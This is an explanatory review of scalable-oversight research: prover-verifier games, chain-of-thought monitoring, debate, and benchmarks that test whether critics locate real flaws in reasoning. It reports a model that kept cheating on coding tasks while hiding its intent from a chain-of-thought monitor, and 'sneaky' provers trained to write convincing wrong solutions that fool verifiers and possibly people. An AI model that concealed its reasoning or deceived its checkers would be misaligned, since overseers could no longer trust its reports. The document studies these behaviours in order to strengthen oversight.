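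OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, presents 722 research manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. A Lean proof gives readers a step-level guarantee, so mathematicians can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. For the other manuscripts, they need to check the argument itself, which OpenAI warns could contain errors.

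### The reasoning that developers leave unrewarded

Current reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer, and users often see only the final response or a summary. Many safety researchers advise against applying process supervision to this hidden text, even though it contains the most steps, because they want to use it for monitoring. A model that plans to cheat on a test may write down the plan, where a monitor can find it. If training penalizes such plans, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down.

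In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention. They recommend not applying strong training pressure to the chain of thought, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result.

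Rewarding valid steps is a milder intervention than penalizing bad intentions, but it carries a similar risk. If training penalizes a model for cancelling the sixes in 16/64 in its hidden chain of thought, the model may learn to recall the answer and write out the division by 16. The reasoning would then look better, but a monitor could learn less from it about how the model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues propose extra rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and lets another model recover it. These rewards also put optimization pressure on the chain of thought, and their measures would not show whether a model had begun to leave out something a monitor would object to.

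This conflict hardly arose in the earlier experiments, because the steps that people graded made up the model's whole written solution. A developer who wants to keep the chain of thought for monitoring can instead supervise the steps of the solution that the model presents afterwards. In DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, the verifier grades the proof in the final response, and the generator can try and abandon bad ideas before it writes that proof. An argument-level guarantee from such training covers only the presented argument, and the ungraded chain of thought remains some of the best evidence of whether that argument is faithful.

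## Prover-verifier training for checkable solutions

A model trained against a fixed reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Prover-verifier training uses this tendency to train a better verifier. A strong model, the prover, learns to write convincing solutions, some of them deliberately wrong. A weaker model, the verifier, learns from these to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If this works, the verifier becomes hard to fool, and the prover's honest solutions become easy for a weaker reader to check.

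### Who moves first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability v that the answer is yes. Training pushes the verifier towards the true answer and the prover towards getting a yes, whatever the truth is. Each player tries to keep its loss small:

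verifier's loss: −log v if the answer is yes, −log(1 − v) if it is no

prover's loss: −log v in both cases

The players' interests coincide when the answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Whether the prover supplies useful evidence depends on which player moves first, meaning which one fixes its strategy before the other picks its best reply.

Suppose the prover moves first and the answer is yes for half the questions. If its messages let the verifier assign a probability of 99% to yes when that is the correct answer and 1% when it isn't, the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the prover sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier's best option is to assign 50% to yes on every question, and the prover's loss falls to 0.69. The prover's best strategy is therefore to reveal nothing, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

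If the verifier moves first, it can commit to accepting only evidence that checks out. The prover's best reply is to supply real evidence whenever there is any. The verifier must also commit before it sees the question, since otherwise it can fix on the right answer without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play. Only two guarantee that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it forms a complete and sound protocol. In both, the verifier commits before the prover moves and before the question is revealed. If both players commit at once, the game can also have a useless equilibrium in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it.

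In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to name the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. It could see only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. High accuracy in training proves little, because the verifier may have learned to spot a habit of the current prover. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover, and also searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. It still rejected nearly all false claims, while another verifier trained with an always-helpful prover rejected none.

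In this task, a verifier that rejects wrong answers must also reject bad arguments for right ones. A location with no plus sign looks the same whether or not the right plus sign is elsewhere in the image, so a verifier that accepts it as evidence in the true cases will also accept it in the false ones. With written solutions that state an answer, a verifier can reject wrong answers and still accept bad arguments for right ones.

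The theorem also depends on narrow assumptions, including that the prover always sends the same message for the same question. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that when these assumptions are relaxed, an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol, or vice versa. They recover the result for a game with several messages whose losses depend on the worst case instead of the average.

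Hammond and Adam-Day then trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle planted bug. The game with several messages improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone. However, a change to the training procedure also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. They warn against treating their work in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

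### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, adapted the game to full written solutions. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems, including about 100,000 synthetic ones. The prover writes a solution z to a problem x, and a program compares its final answer with the known one. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. For a helpful prover π, the two conditions are:

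Completeness: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ in the same model family, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly at the equilibria in which the verifier moves first. The proof assumes that the prover can represent any function from problems to solutions, which no real model can do. In practice, they look for a helpful prover whose solutions are usually correct and usually accepted by the verifier, and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

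A single model plays both provers, with a prompt that tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The verifier and the prover train on separate halves of the problems. Each round of the main run has three stages:

1. The verifier starts again from its initial weights. It trains on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half with right answers and half with wrong ones.
2. The prover also starts again and trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, playing each role half the time.
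3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. If z₁ has the right answer and z₂ a wrong one, training tries to reduce

−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂))

where V is the verifier's score before any scaling and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This raises the score of the solution with the right answer relative to the other. A small extra term keeps the scores close to zero.

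The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its solutions to the same problem in the same role. Here is the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above or below that average:

| Role | Final answer | Score 0.8 above average | Score 0.8 below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | +0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +0.8 | −1 |
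| Sneaky | Right | −0.8 | −1 |

The flat penalty of −1 departs from the theory by making it more important for a prover to be convincing than to play its assigned role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, but training went worse. The two provers settled into different styles, and a very small model could tell their solutions apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can then separate correct solutions from incorrect ones by style, without learning to recognize errors.

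### Flaws that leave the answer right

In a late round, the sneaky prover wrote a convincing solution to a problem about painting an apartment. Tom and Jerry need to cover 1,150 square feet and are splitting the cost of the paint. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. Since 1,150/400 is 2.875, they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover instead gives 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounds it up to 4 gallons, and concludes that each pays $100.

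Suppose the solution had given 2.95 instead. This also rounds up to 3 gallons, so the final answer is $75. The division is still wrong, but correct(x, z) is now 1. If this solution scores 0.8 above average, the sneaky prover loses 0.8 for writing it and the helpful prover gains 0.8. Training the verifier pushes this solution's score above that of the $100 solution. Comparing it with a solution that divides correctly provides no training signal, because both have the right final answer.

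The objective therefore targets only answer-level soundness. The sneaky prover never gains from a flawed argument that reaches the right answer, and the verifier gets no training signal to reject one. The prompt for the sneaky role also fits this objective, since it includes an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw and a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or "if you do not change the answer".

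This is an interpretation of the training objective, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test how their verifiers treat such solutions. They acknowledge that their definition may not capture everything people want from legibility. Taken literally, the two conditions don't require the verifier to use the working, because a verifier with every correct answer stored in advance could meet both.

A small verifier that can't solve the problems has to rely on the steps, so in practice it may learn more than the objective requires. For example, cancelling digits in a fraction usually gives a wrong answer, so a verifier that can't reduce fractions would probably learn to give that step a low score everywhere, including in 16/64, where it gives the right answer. In a similar result from 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answer labels agreed more closely with people's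 step labels than with the answer labels.

But under this objective, a flaw should lower the score only to the extent that it predicts a wrong answer. If a verifier can detect that 2.95 and 2.875 both round up to 3, the objective doesn't reward it for penalizing the bad division. A more capable verifier could therefore penalize harmless errors less, though nobody has measured this for the verifiers in the experiment.

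### What a step-level label would change

Suppose training replaced correct(x, z) with correct(x, z) × valid(x, z), where valid(x, z) is 1 if every step of the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. The solution with 2.95 would then count as wrong. The sneaky prover could earn a reward for making it convincing, and the helpful prover would lose reward for writing it. The verifier would also learn from comparisons between two solutions with the same right answer, only one of which has valid steps.

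The theorem would still hold. Its proof uses the label only as a yes-or-no mark and requires every problem to have at least one solution of each kind. At equilibrium, the verifier would assign 0 to every solution with an invalid step, so no accepted argument would contain an unflagged error. The verifier still wouldn't locate the invalid step, because it gives each solution a single score.

The main obstacle is that step labels are expensive and imperfect. If the labeller misses a flaw, training rewards the helpful prover for using it and the verifier for accepting it. A cheaper way to get labels would be to have a model break a step in a valid solution without changing the answer, though someone would still have to confirm that the step is invalid.

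*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a theoretical method that uses labels on the reasoning itself to train a verifier that never accepts a faulty chain of reasoning on any problem. The method starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and discards those that disagree with the training examples. The final verifier accepts a chain only if all the remaining candidates do. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so the final verifier rejects every faulty chain.

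However, the verifier may reject valid reasoning, and the number of examples the theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Thirty independent yes-or-no settings give about a billion candidates, so the method is impractical for neural networks. But its guarantee is about the reasoning, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' soundness condition is about the answer.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies a verifier that checks each step of a solution as a model generates it. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without an error about 12% of the time. With a perfect step verifier and up to three attempts at each step, the success rate rises to about 98%. The paper proves that a learned verifier can produce this kind of improvement, even if the models that propose the steps adapt to its earlier verdicts. The proof requires a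 source of correct step labels during learning.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

To see what happens without a verifier, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover solely to get correct answers. It became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

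The researchers then asked contractors to judge solutions from different stages of this training, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. The contractors could reliably tell whether the initial model's solutions were correct, but they became less accurate and slower with solutions from later in training. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where a check is most useful.

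When trained with the verifier, by contrast, the helpful prover solved more problems from round to round, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the initial model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge.

The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover and worked for at most four hours. They couldn't use calculators or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether their judgments were correct. The researchers removed four contractors who did no better than chance. They also left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round.

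The researchers instructed contractors to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. But they had labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and they appear to have scored the contractors against those labels. If so, a contractor who followed the instructions by rejecting the solution with 2.95 would have been marked wrong.

In the paper's example task, a solution adds up the weights of several animals and a container and reaches the right total, 260 pounds. But it includes the claim that "the pink frog is a green toad", when in the problem they only weigh the same. Contractors are instructed to be lenient about language, so they should presumably accept the solution, though a stricter reader might not.

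The study is therefore good evidence that the training helps people in a hurry tell whether an answer is right. It can't show whether people noticed more invalid steps, because contractors only chose "true" or "false" and didn't say where they saw an error. Forty-five seconds was also often too short to check everything, as stated in the instructions.

### Attacks on verifiers and on people

Legibility also requires that a reader notice deliberate errors. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and irrelevant remarks. Later ones were more like the painting solution, with one wrong number in otherwise sound work. Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by asking GPT-4 to rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The flaws had become more localized,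 but GPT-4 could still find them when it looked at the solution piece by piece.

Averaging these ratings over steps is also a poor way to measure an argument. If nine steps of a solution each score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is 0.9, even though the conclusion may depend entirely on the tenth.

In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, ten contractors were fairly good at judging the sneaky solutions, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. They had a one-minute limit and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy in later rounds and fatigue could have lowered it, so the decline may not be due to subtler flaws in the solutions.

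The main study contained only solutions from the helpful prover, the initial model and the prover trained on answers alone, so none of its wrong solutions were written to deceive. The pilot is therefore the only human evidence about deliberate deception, and it gives no sign that people became harder to fool. If the decline is real, the sneaky prover got better at deceiving people while the verifier became more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover's solutions to train critics. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training a strong model to mislead a weaker one could also lead to manipulation of people.

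To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them and counted the training steps each prover needed to succeed. The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds and against larger verifiers, with size measured by the amount of computing used in initial training. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on versions from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it was a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until about the last round.

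| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The usual improvement over the rounds |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that doesn't become more robust |

The failures with very small verifiers and with verifiers the same size as the prover may be due to poorly chosen training settings. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. The human judgments for the equal-sized verifier come from the same flawed pilot.

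They note that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover in the model family. A verifier that survives 8,000 steps takes more effort to attack, but this result does not bound how often a sustained attack by a prover would succeed.

### Verifiers that someone has proved sound

Such a bound is possible if a person writes the verifier as a program and proves it sound. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to convince verifiers of this kind. They tried the approach on a small model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves its answer.

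For example, a short proof shows that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12. Both numbers are divisible by 12, and 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12. Any number that divides both 60 and 84 must therefore also divide 12, so no common divisor is larger than 12. A verifier needs only a few arithmetic operations to check this proof, and no prover can make it accept a wrong answer.

Suppose a verifier has a soundness error of s, and a trained model proves its answers to the verifier with probability β, averaged over questions. The model's answers are then right with probability at least β − s. With β = 95% and s = 1%, that is at least 94%. A user with a single question can run the verifier on the answer instead of relying on this average.

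Soundness here also applies to answers. In the example, the verifier checks the whole proof, so an accepted proof is valid as well. In protocols that check only random parts of a longer proof, harmless errors may go unnoticed. Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. The one they call outcome-supervised rewards the model when the verifier accepts, and the one they call process-supervised trains the model to imitate records of accepted exchanges. But the "process" is the model's exchange with the verifier, which need not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

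The method works only on tasks for which someone can write such a verifier, which rules out most questions that depend on human judgement. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a language model that had no proof of soundness. This model questioned another model, the prover, about difficult science and general-knowledge problems and accepted some of its answers without asking for a revision. Those answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. When the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, the verifier rejected most of its attempts. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how well a human reviewer would do.

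### The legibility tax

The helpful prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment never became as accurate as the prover trained only on answers. They call the difference a legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it has to be checkable as well as correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only on answers.

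Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may overstate the legibility tax. They could have stopped the answer-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow. Their prover also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so training it to write clearly may have made it worse at solving problems. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. This would also avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought.

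Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first train a solver to get right answers and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training alternates between the translators and the verifier, much as in the original game. Kim and Lee also relax the completeness condition so that it requires only that the verifier accept a solution when its answer is right. The solver can get some problems wrong without violating this condition.

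They used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, for the solver and translators, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems from an expanded version of GSM8K, the accuracies were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

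The translator preserves almost all of the solver's accuracy, but the comparison with the ordinary game is less informative than it looks. Kim and Lee's version of that game differs from the original in its models, training algorithm, verifier loss and prompts. They stopped the game in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The prover also had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first, which they say could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

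Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is easy to achieve because the translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and tells the translator to end with it, which it did in 99.8% of the test cases. The prompt also asks for the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't check this. If the solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 and the translator instead divides both numbers by 16, the translation counts as faithful. It would also count if the solver divided correctly and the translator cancelled the sixes. Faithfulness usually means that an argument reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a much stronger requirement.

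The translations need to be easier to check, but Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They do report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, though one of their examples suggests that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training against the verifier, the translator's solution is wordy but includes every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

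The sneaky translator's solution from the same round contains the same two steps but ends with 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. That is easy with numbers this small, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader most needs to see.

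## Tests of whether critics and judges name the real flaw

The contractors who judged Kirchner and colleagues' solutions answered only "true" or "false", and most experiments on debate have collected the same kind of verdict. These verdicts show how often judges accept wrong answers, but not whether a judge who rejects a wrong answer has seen what is wrong with it. To test that, researchers need arguments whose flaws they already know, and must ask the judge or critic to name the flaw.

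### What debate experiments scored

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. After three rounds, human judges chose the correct answer of the two 88% of the time, and model judges 76%. With no help, the figures were 60% and 48%. In consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%.

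A judge can score well in such a debate by choosing the side with better quotations, without working out where the other side's argument fails. Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. The most common cause was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. They did not do the same analysis for right verdicts, which would have shown how often judges had spotted the losing side's actual error.

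*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when a weak judge had the same information as the debaters, it did little or no better with a debate than by answering the question alone.

In one side experiment, cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. In the study's standard format, both debaters write at the same time, so in a one-round debate neither has read the other's argument, and neither can point out a flaw in it except by guessing what the other will say. Since judges were about as accurate without rebuttals, the debates' usefulness probably didn't come mainly from debaters exposing each other's mistakes.

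The benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the true answer instead of the false one, not whether critics or judges name the real flaw. In a small demonstration on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, the judge was a small model without a calculator, and some of the systems it judged had one. Arguing for the true answer had the largest advantage under debate. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because talking with the judge gave the consultant more chances to mislead it.

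This score also depends only on the probabilities the judge gives to answers. The protocol gets the same score whether the judge doubts that 13/34 = 1/4 because of a superstition about the number 13 or because the threes aren't factors and can't be cancelled.

More recent work on debate still focuses on whether answers are correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a critic's argument helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge, acknowledges that its accuracy measure would credit a right answer even if the reasoning behind it were flawed.

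That paper also describes a drawback of scoring only answers. The judge, and the opponent if there is one, are told that the decision depends on whether the final answer is correct. If they find a flaw in Alice's reasoning, they still have to work out the answer themselves, because hers may be right anyway. This is much harder than pointing to one bad step. The hope behind debate was that a judge could rely on the bad step alone.

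### Five datasets with known flaws

FindTheFlaws was built for the missing measurement. Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions and arguments in five datasets and had experts identify what was wrong with the flawed ones:

- Modified TheoremQA has 95 university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and science. Each comes with an expert's solution and a copy in which a model planted an error.
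- GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 very hard science questions, each with a valid and a flawed solution. Experts rewrote most of the flawed solutions so that they would fool a non-specialist, and marked the first wrong step.
- Adversarial MedQA has questions from medical exams, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 got four out of five wrong. The errors are the model's own, and clinicians described them.
- Python650 has 648 programming problems. About half come with a correct program and half with a program containing a subtle bug, and each program has one argument that it works and one that it doesn't.
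- CELS has 452 model-written arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. At least two experts marked every sentence.

The researchers gave models two tasks. In the match task, the model says whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, it names the error in a flawed solution and gets credit only if the expert named the same error. For TheoremQA and GPQA, this is the first error in the solution. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in 2025. The table gives the best score by any model next to a baseline.

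| Dataset | Match, best model (F1) | Match, baseline (F1) | Error named, best model | Error named, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 69% | 79% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 87% | 91% |
| Python650, programs | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Python650, arguments with the wrong verdict | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| CELS, law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
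| CELS, Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| CELS, surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Most of the baselines are other human experts, but for GPQA and TheoremQA the baseline is o3, which was shown the valid and flawed solutions side by side, told which was which, and asked to describe the first error. Even with that information, o3 agreed with the experts only 79% of the time on GPQA. A critic that sees only the flawed solution is unlikely to do much better.

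The clinicians are a weak standard for comparison, so the medical result is a less clear win for the models than it looks. On questions chosen for being hard, the clinicians agreed with the dataset's labels only about half the time, even after the researchers had dropped 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two original clinicians gave the official answer. A panel of clinicians might have done much better than one working alone.

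The match scores are also hard to compare with the error-naming scores. F1 here measures how well a model recognizes valid solutions, combining the share of valid solutions it accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are valid. If half the solutions in a dataset were flawed, a model that accepted every solution would score 0.67.

### Rejecting a flawed solution for the wrong reason

A more direct comparison is possible with the fuller figures that Recchia and colleagues give for five slightly older models. For GPQA Diamond Plus they are:

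| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Expert's error named | Valid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

The small reasoning model o3-mini rejected 183 of the 191 flawed solutions but named the error the expert had marked in only 118 of them. It therefore rejected at least 65 flawed solutions without naming the marked error. It also rejected 85 of the 191 valid solutions, so at most 118 of its 268 rejections, or 44%, came with the right flaw. The first column alone makes o3-mini look like a much better critic than it is.

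The 65 cases count against λ, the bound on flawed arguments that a protocol rejects without locating a flaw, and the 85 count against φ, the bound on false alarms. Some of the 65 may have been scored too harshly, because the model got no credit for naming a real error that came after the first one. The side-by-side baseline shows that reasonable readers can disagree about which error comes first.

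The gap probably exists because these models can often answer the question themselves. A model that gets a different answer from the solution has good grounds to reject it, like the judge in the first section who divides 13 by 34 on a calculator. But the model still has to explain the rejection, and it may pick a step that only looks suspicious. If its own answer is wrong, it will reject a valid solution in the same way. The study didn't test this explanation.

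The size of the gap depends on the subject as well as the model. On the legal arguments, o3-mini named the expert's error in 46% of the flawed sentences and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 82%. On the Lojban arguments, o3-mini did better, at 72% compared with 62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who chose a critic for its results in one field could therefore end up with the weaker critic for another.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

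The Alt Meta Python650 subset of FindTheFlaws is the most relevant to an argument-level guarantee. It contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but explain it badly. The equivalent for fractions would be an argument that 13/34 = 1/4 is wrong "because 34 is even". An answer-level check can't detect the flaw because the verdict is right, so finding it requires reading the argument.

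The models did far worse on arguments with the right verdict than on those with the wrong one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the expert's objection 61% of the time when the argument's verdict was wrong and 19% of the time when it was right. GPT-4o did so 45% and 9% of the time. In the later tests, the best model scored 77% and 40%. Recchia and colleagues read through common failures and found that both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments with the right verdict.

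The human baseline on this subset, 26%, is harder to interpret because in most cases only one of the two annotators had noticed any flaw. Recchia and colleagues treated that annotator's comments as correct and scored the other annotator against them, so the baseline was bound to be low. The best model scored higher, but this may not mean it is better than the experts at finding flaws. An objection that only one expert raised may also be debatable, and a model that doesn't raise it still loses credit.

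Both problems arise because readers have no sign that an argument is flawed when its conclusion is right. A wrong conclusion would show them that there is an error somewhere, and they could keep looking for it. The evidence about critics and the labels used to test them are therefore weakest for flawed arguments with correct conclusions, which are the arguments that separate the two guarantees.

Another limit of the study is that a language model decided whether each named error matched the expert's. The paper calls this grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both were among the models under test. Recchia and colleagues warn that the grader may favour certain ways of describing an error. The experts also often disagreed with each other. In CELS they agreed on 80% to 84% of sentences, depending on the field, and the tests leave out the rest. This makes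 the labels more reliable, but it may also remove the subtle errors that judges most need help with.

### Critics that write out flaws

Earlier work also found signs of a gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries. Recchia and colleagues report that people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could state the problem. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

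This matters for scalable oversight because the judge sees only what the critic writes. If a model can tell that a summary is misleading but can't say why, the judge has to either trust the model or ignore it. In the human debates about physics, Barnes had the same problem when she was fairly sure that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the bad step.

McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and used these programs to train critics. Because the contractors knew what they had inserted, the researchers could check whether a critique mentioned the real bug. The critics caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

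A developer can usually trade missed bugs for invented ones, or the reverse, so the number of bugs a critic catches means little without the number it invents. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier is a later attempt to keep a critic from being rewarded for invented flaws.

Newer models invent flaws much more often in some subjects than in others. o3-mini rejected 98% of the buggy Python650 programs and about 3% of the correct ones, but it rejected 45% of the valid science solutions. Programs may be easier because a model can trace what the code does on a small input, whereas a step in a chemistry solution may rest on a fact that the model has wrong or doesn't know. The test on programs required only a verdict, so it doesn't show how often o3-mini named the actual bug.

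### Finding the first wrong step

In mathematics, a test can ask only for the number of the wrong step, so researchers don't have to compare two descriptions of an error. ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, does this. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it contains model-written solutions to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Each solution is labeled with its first wrong step or as having none.

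The question covers only the first wrong step because later steps are hard to classify. If step 2 cancels the threes in 13/34 to get 1/4, and step 3 is "1/4 is in lowest terms", then step 3 is true but about the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) handles this by labelling the solution up to each step instead of each step alone. The label is "correct" until the first error and "wrong" from then on, so the first error is the step where the label changes.

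Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step, and b the share of valid solutions that it accepts. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the ProcessBench score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that identifies the wrong step in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 72%, the harmonic mean of the two rates. A checker that accepts every solution scores zero, as does one that always blames some step, because each has a rate of zero on one of the two measures. This test is stricter than most tests of judges because a checker gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution if it blames the wrong step.

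Results published in 2026 suggest that human labels still help. The same paper reports that a new method of training a process reward model gave a 9.2% improvement over ordinary training on step labels. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, still had the best overall result, which the paper attributes to much more step-level supervision. Automatically generated step labels can fail on the cancelled sixes, and a model trained on such labels did very badly, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to unusual examples.

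A checker can find the right step and still misunderstand it. If it blames step 2 of the argument about 16/64 because it believes that 16/64 isn't 1/4, ProcessBench would give it full credit. Some later benchmarks ask for more:

- PRMBench, as *GPRM* (2026) describes it, asks for every wrong step as well as the first.
- MR-Ben asks for the first wrong step, an explanation of the error and a correction. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses only the part about finding the step, presumably because a process reward model outputs scores and can't write an explanation.
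- *LSR-Ben* (2026) moves from mathematics to science and logic, and records the type of each error and the reason the step is wrong.
- Agent Error Bench contains records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as online shopping. The checker has to find the first critical mistake and, in the harder version, the part of the agent responsible for it.

These benchmarks depend on people agreeing about where an error is, and often they don't. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) collected 237 written solutions and labelled each for its final answer and its first genuine error. In an early round of 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, or 64% allowing a difference of one step. The researchers therefore settled the location of each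 error separately instead of relying on either set of labels.

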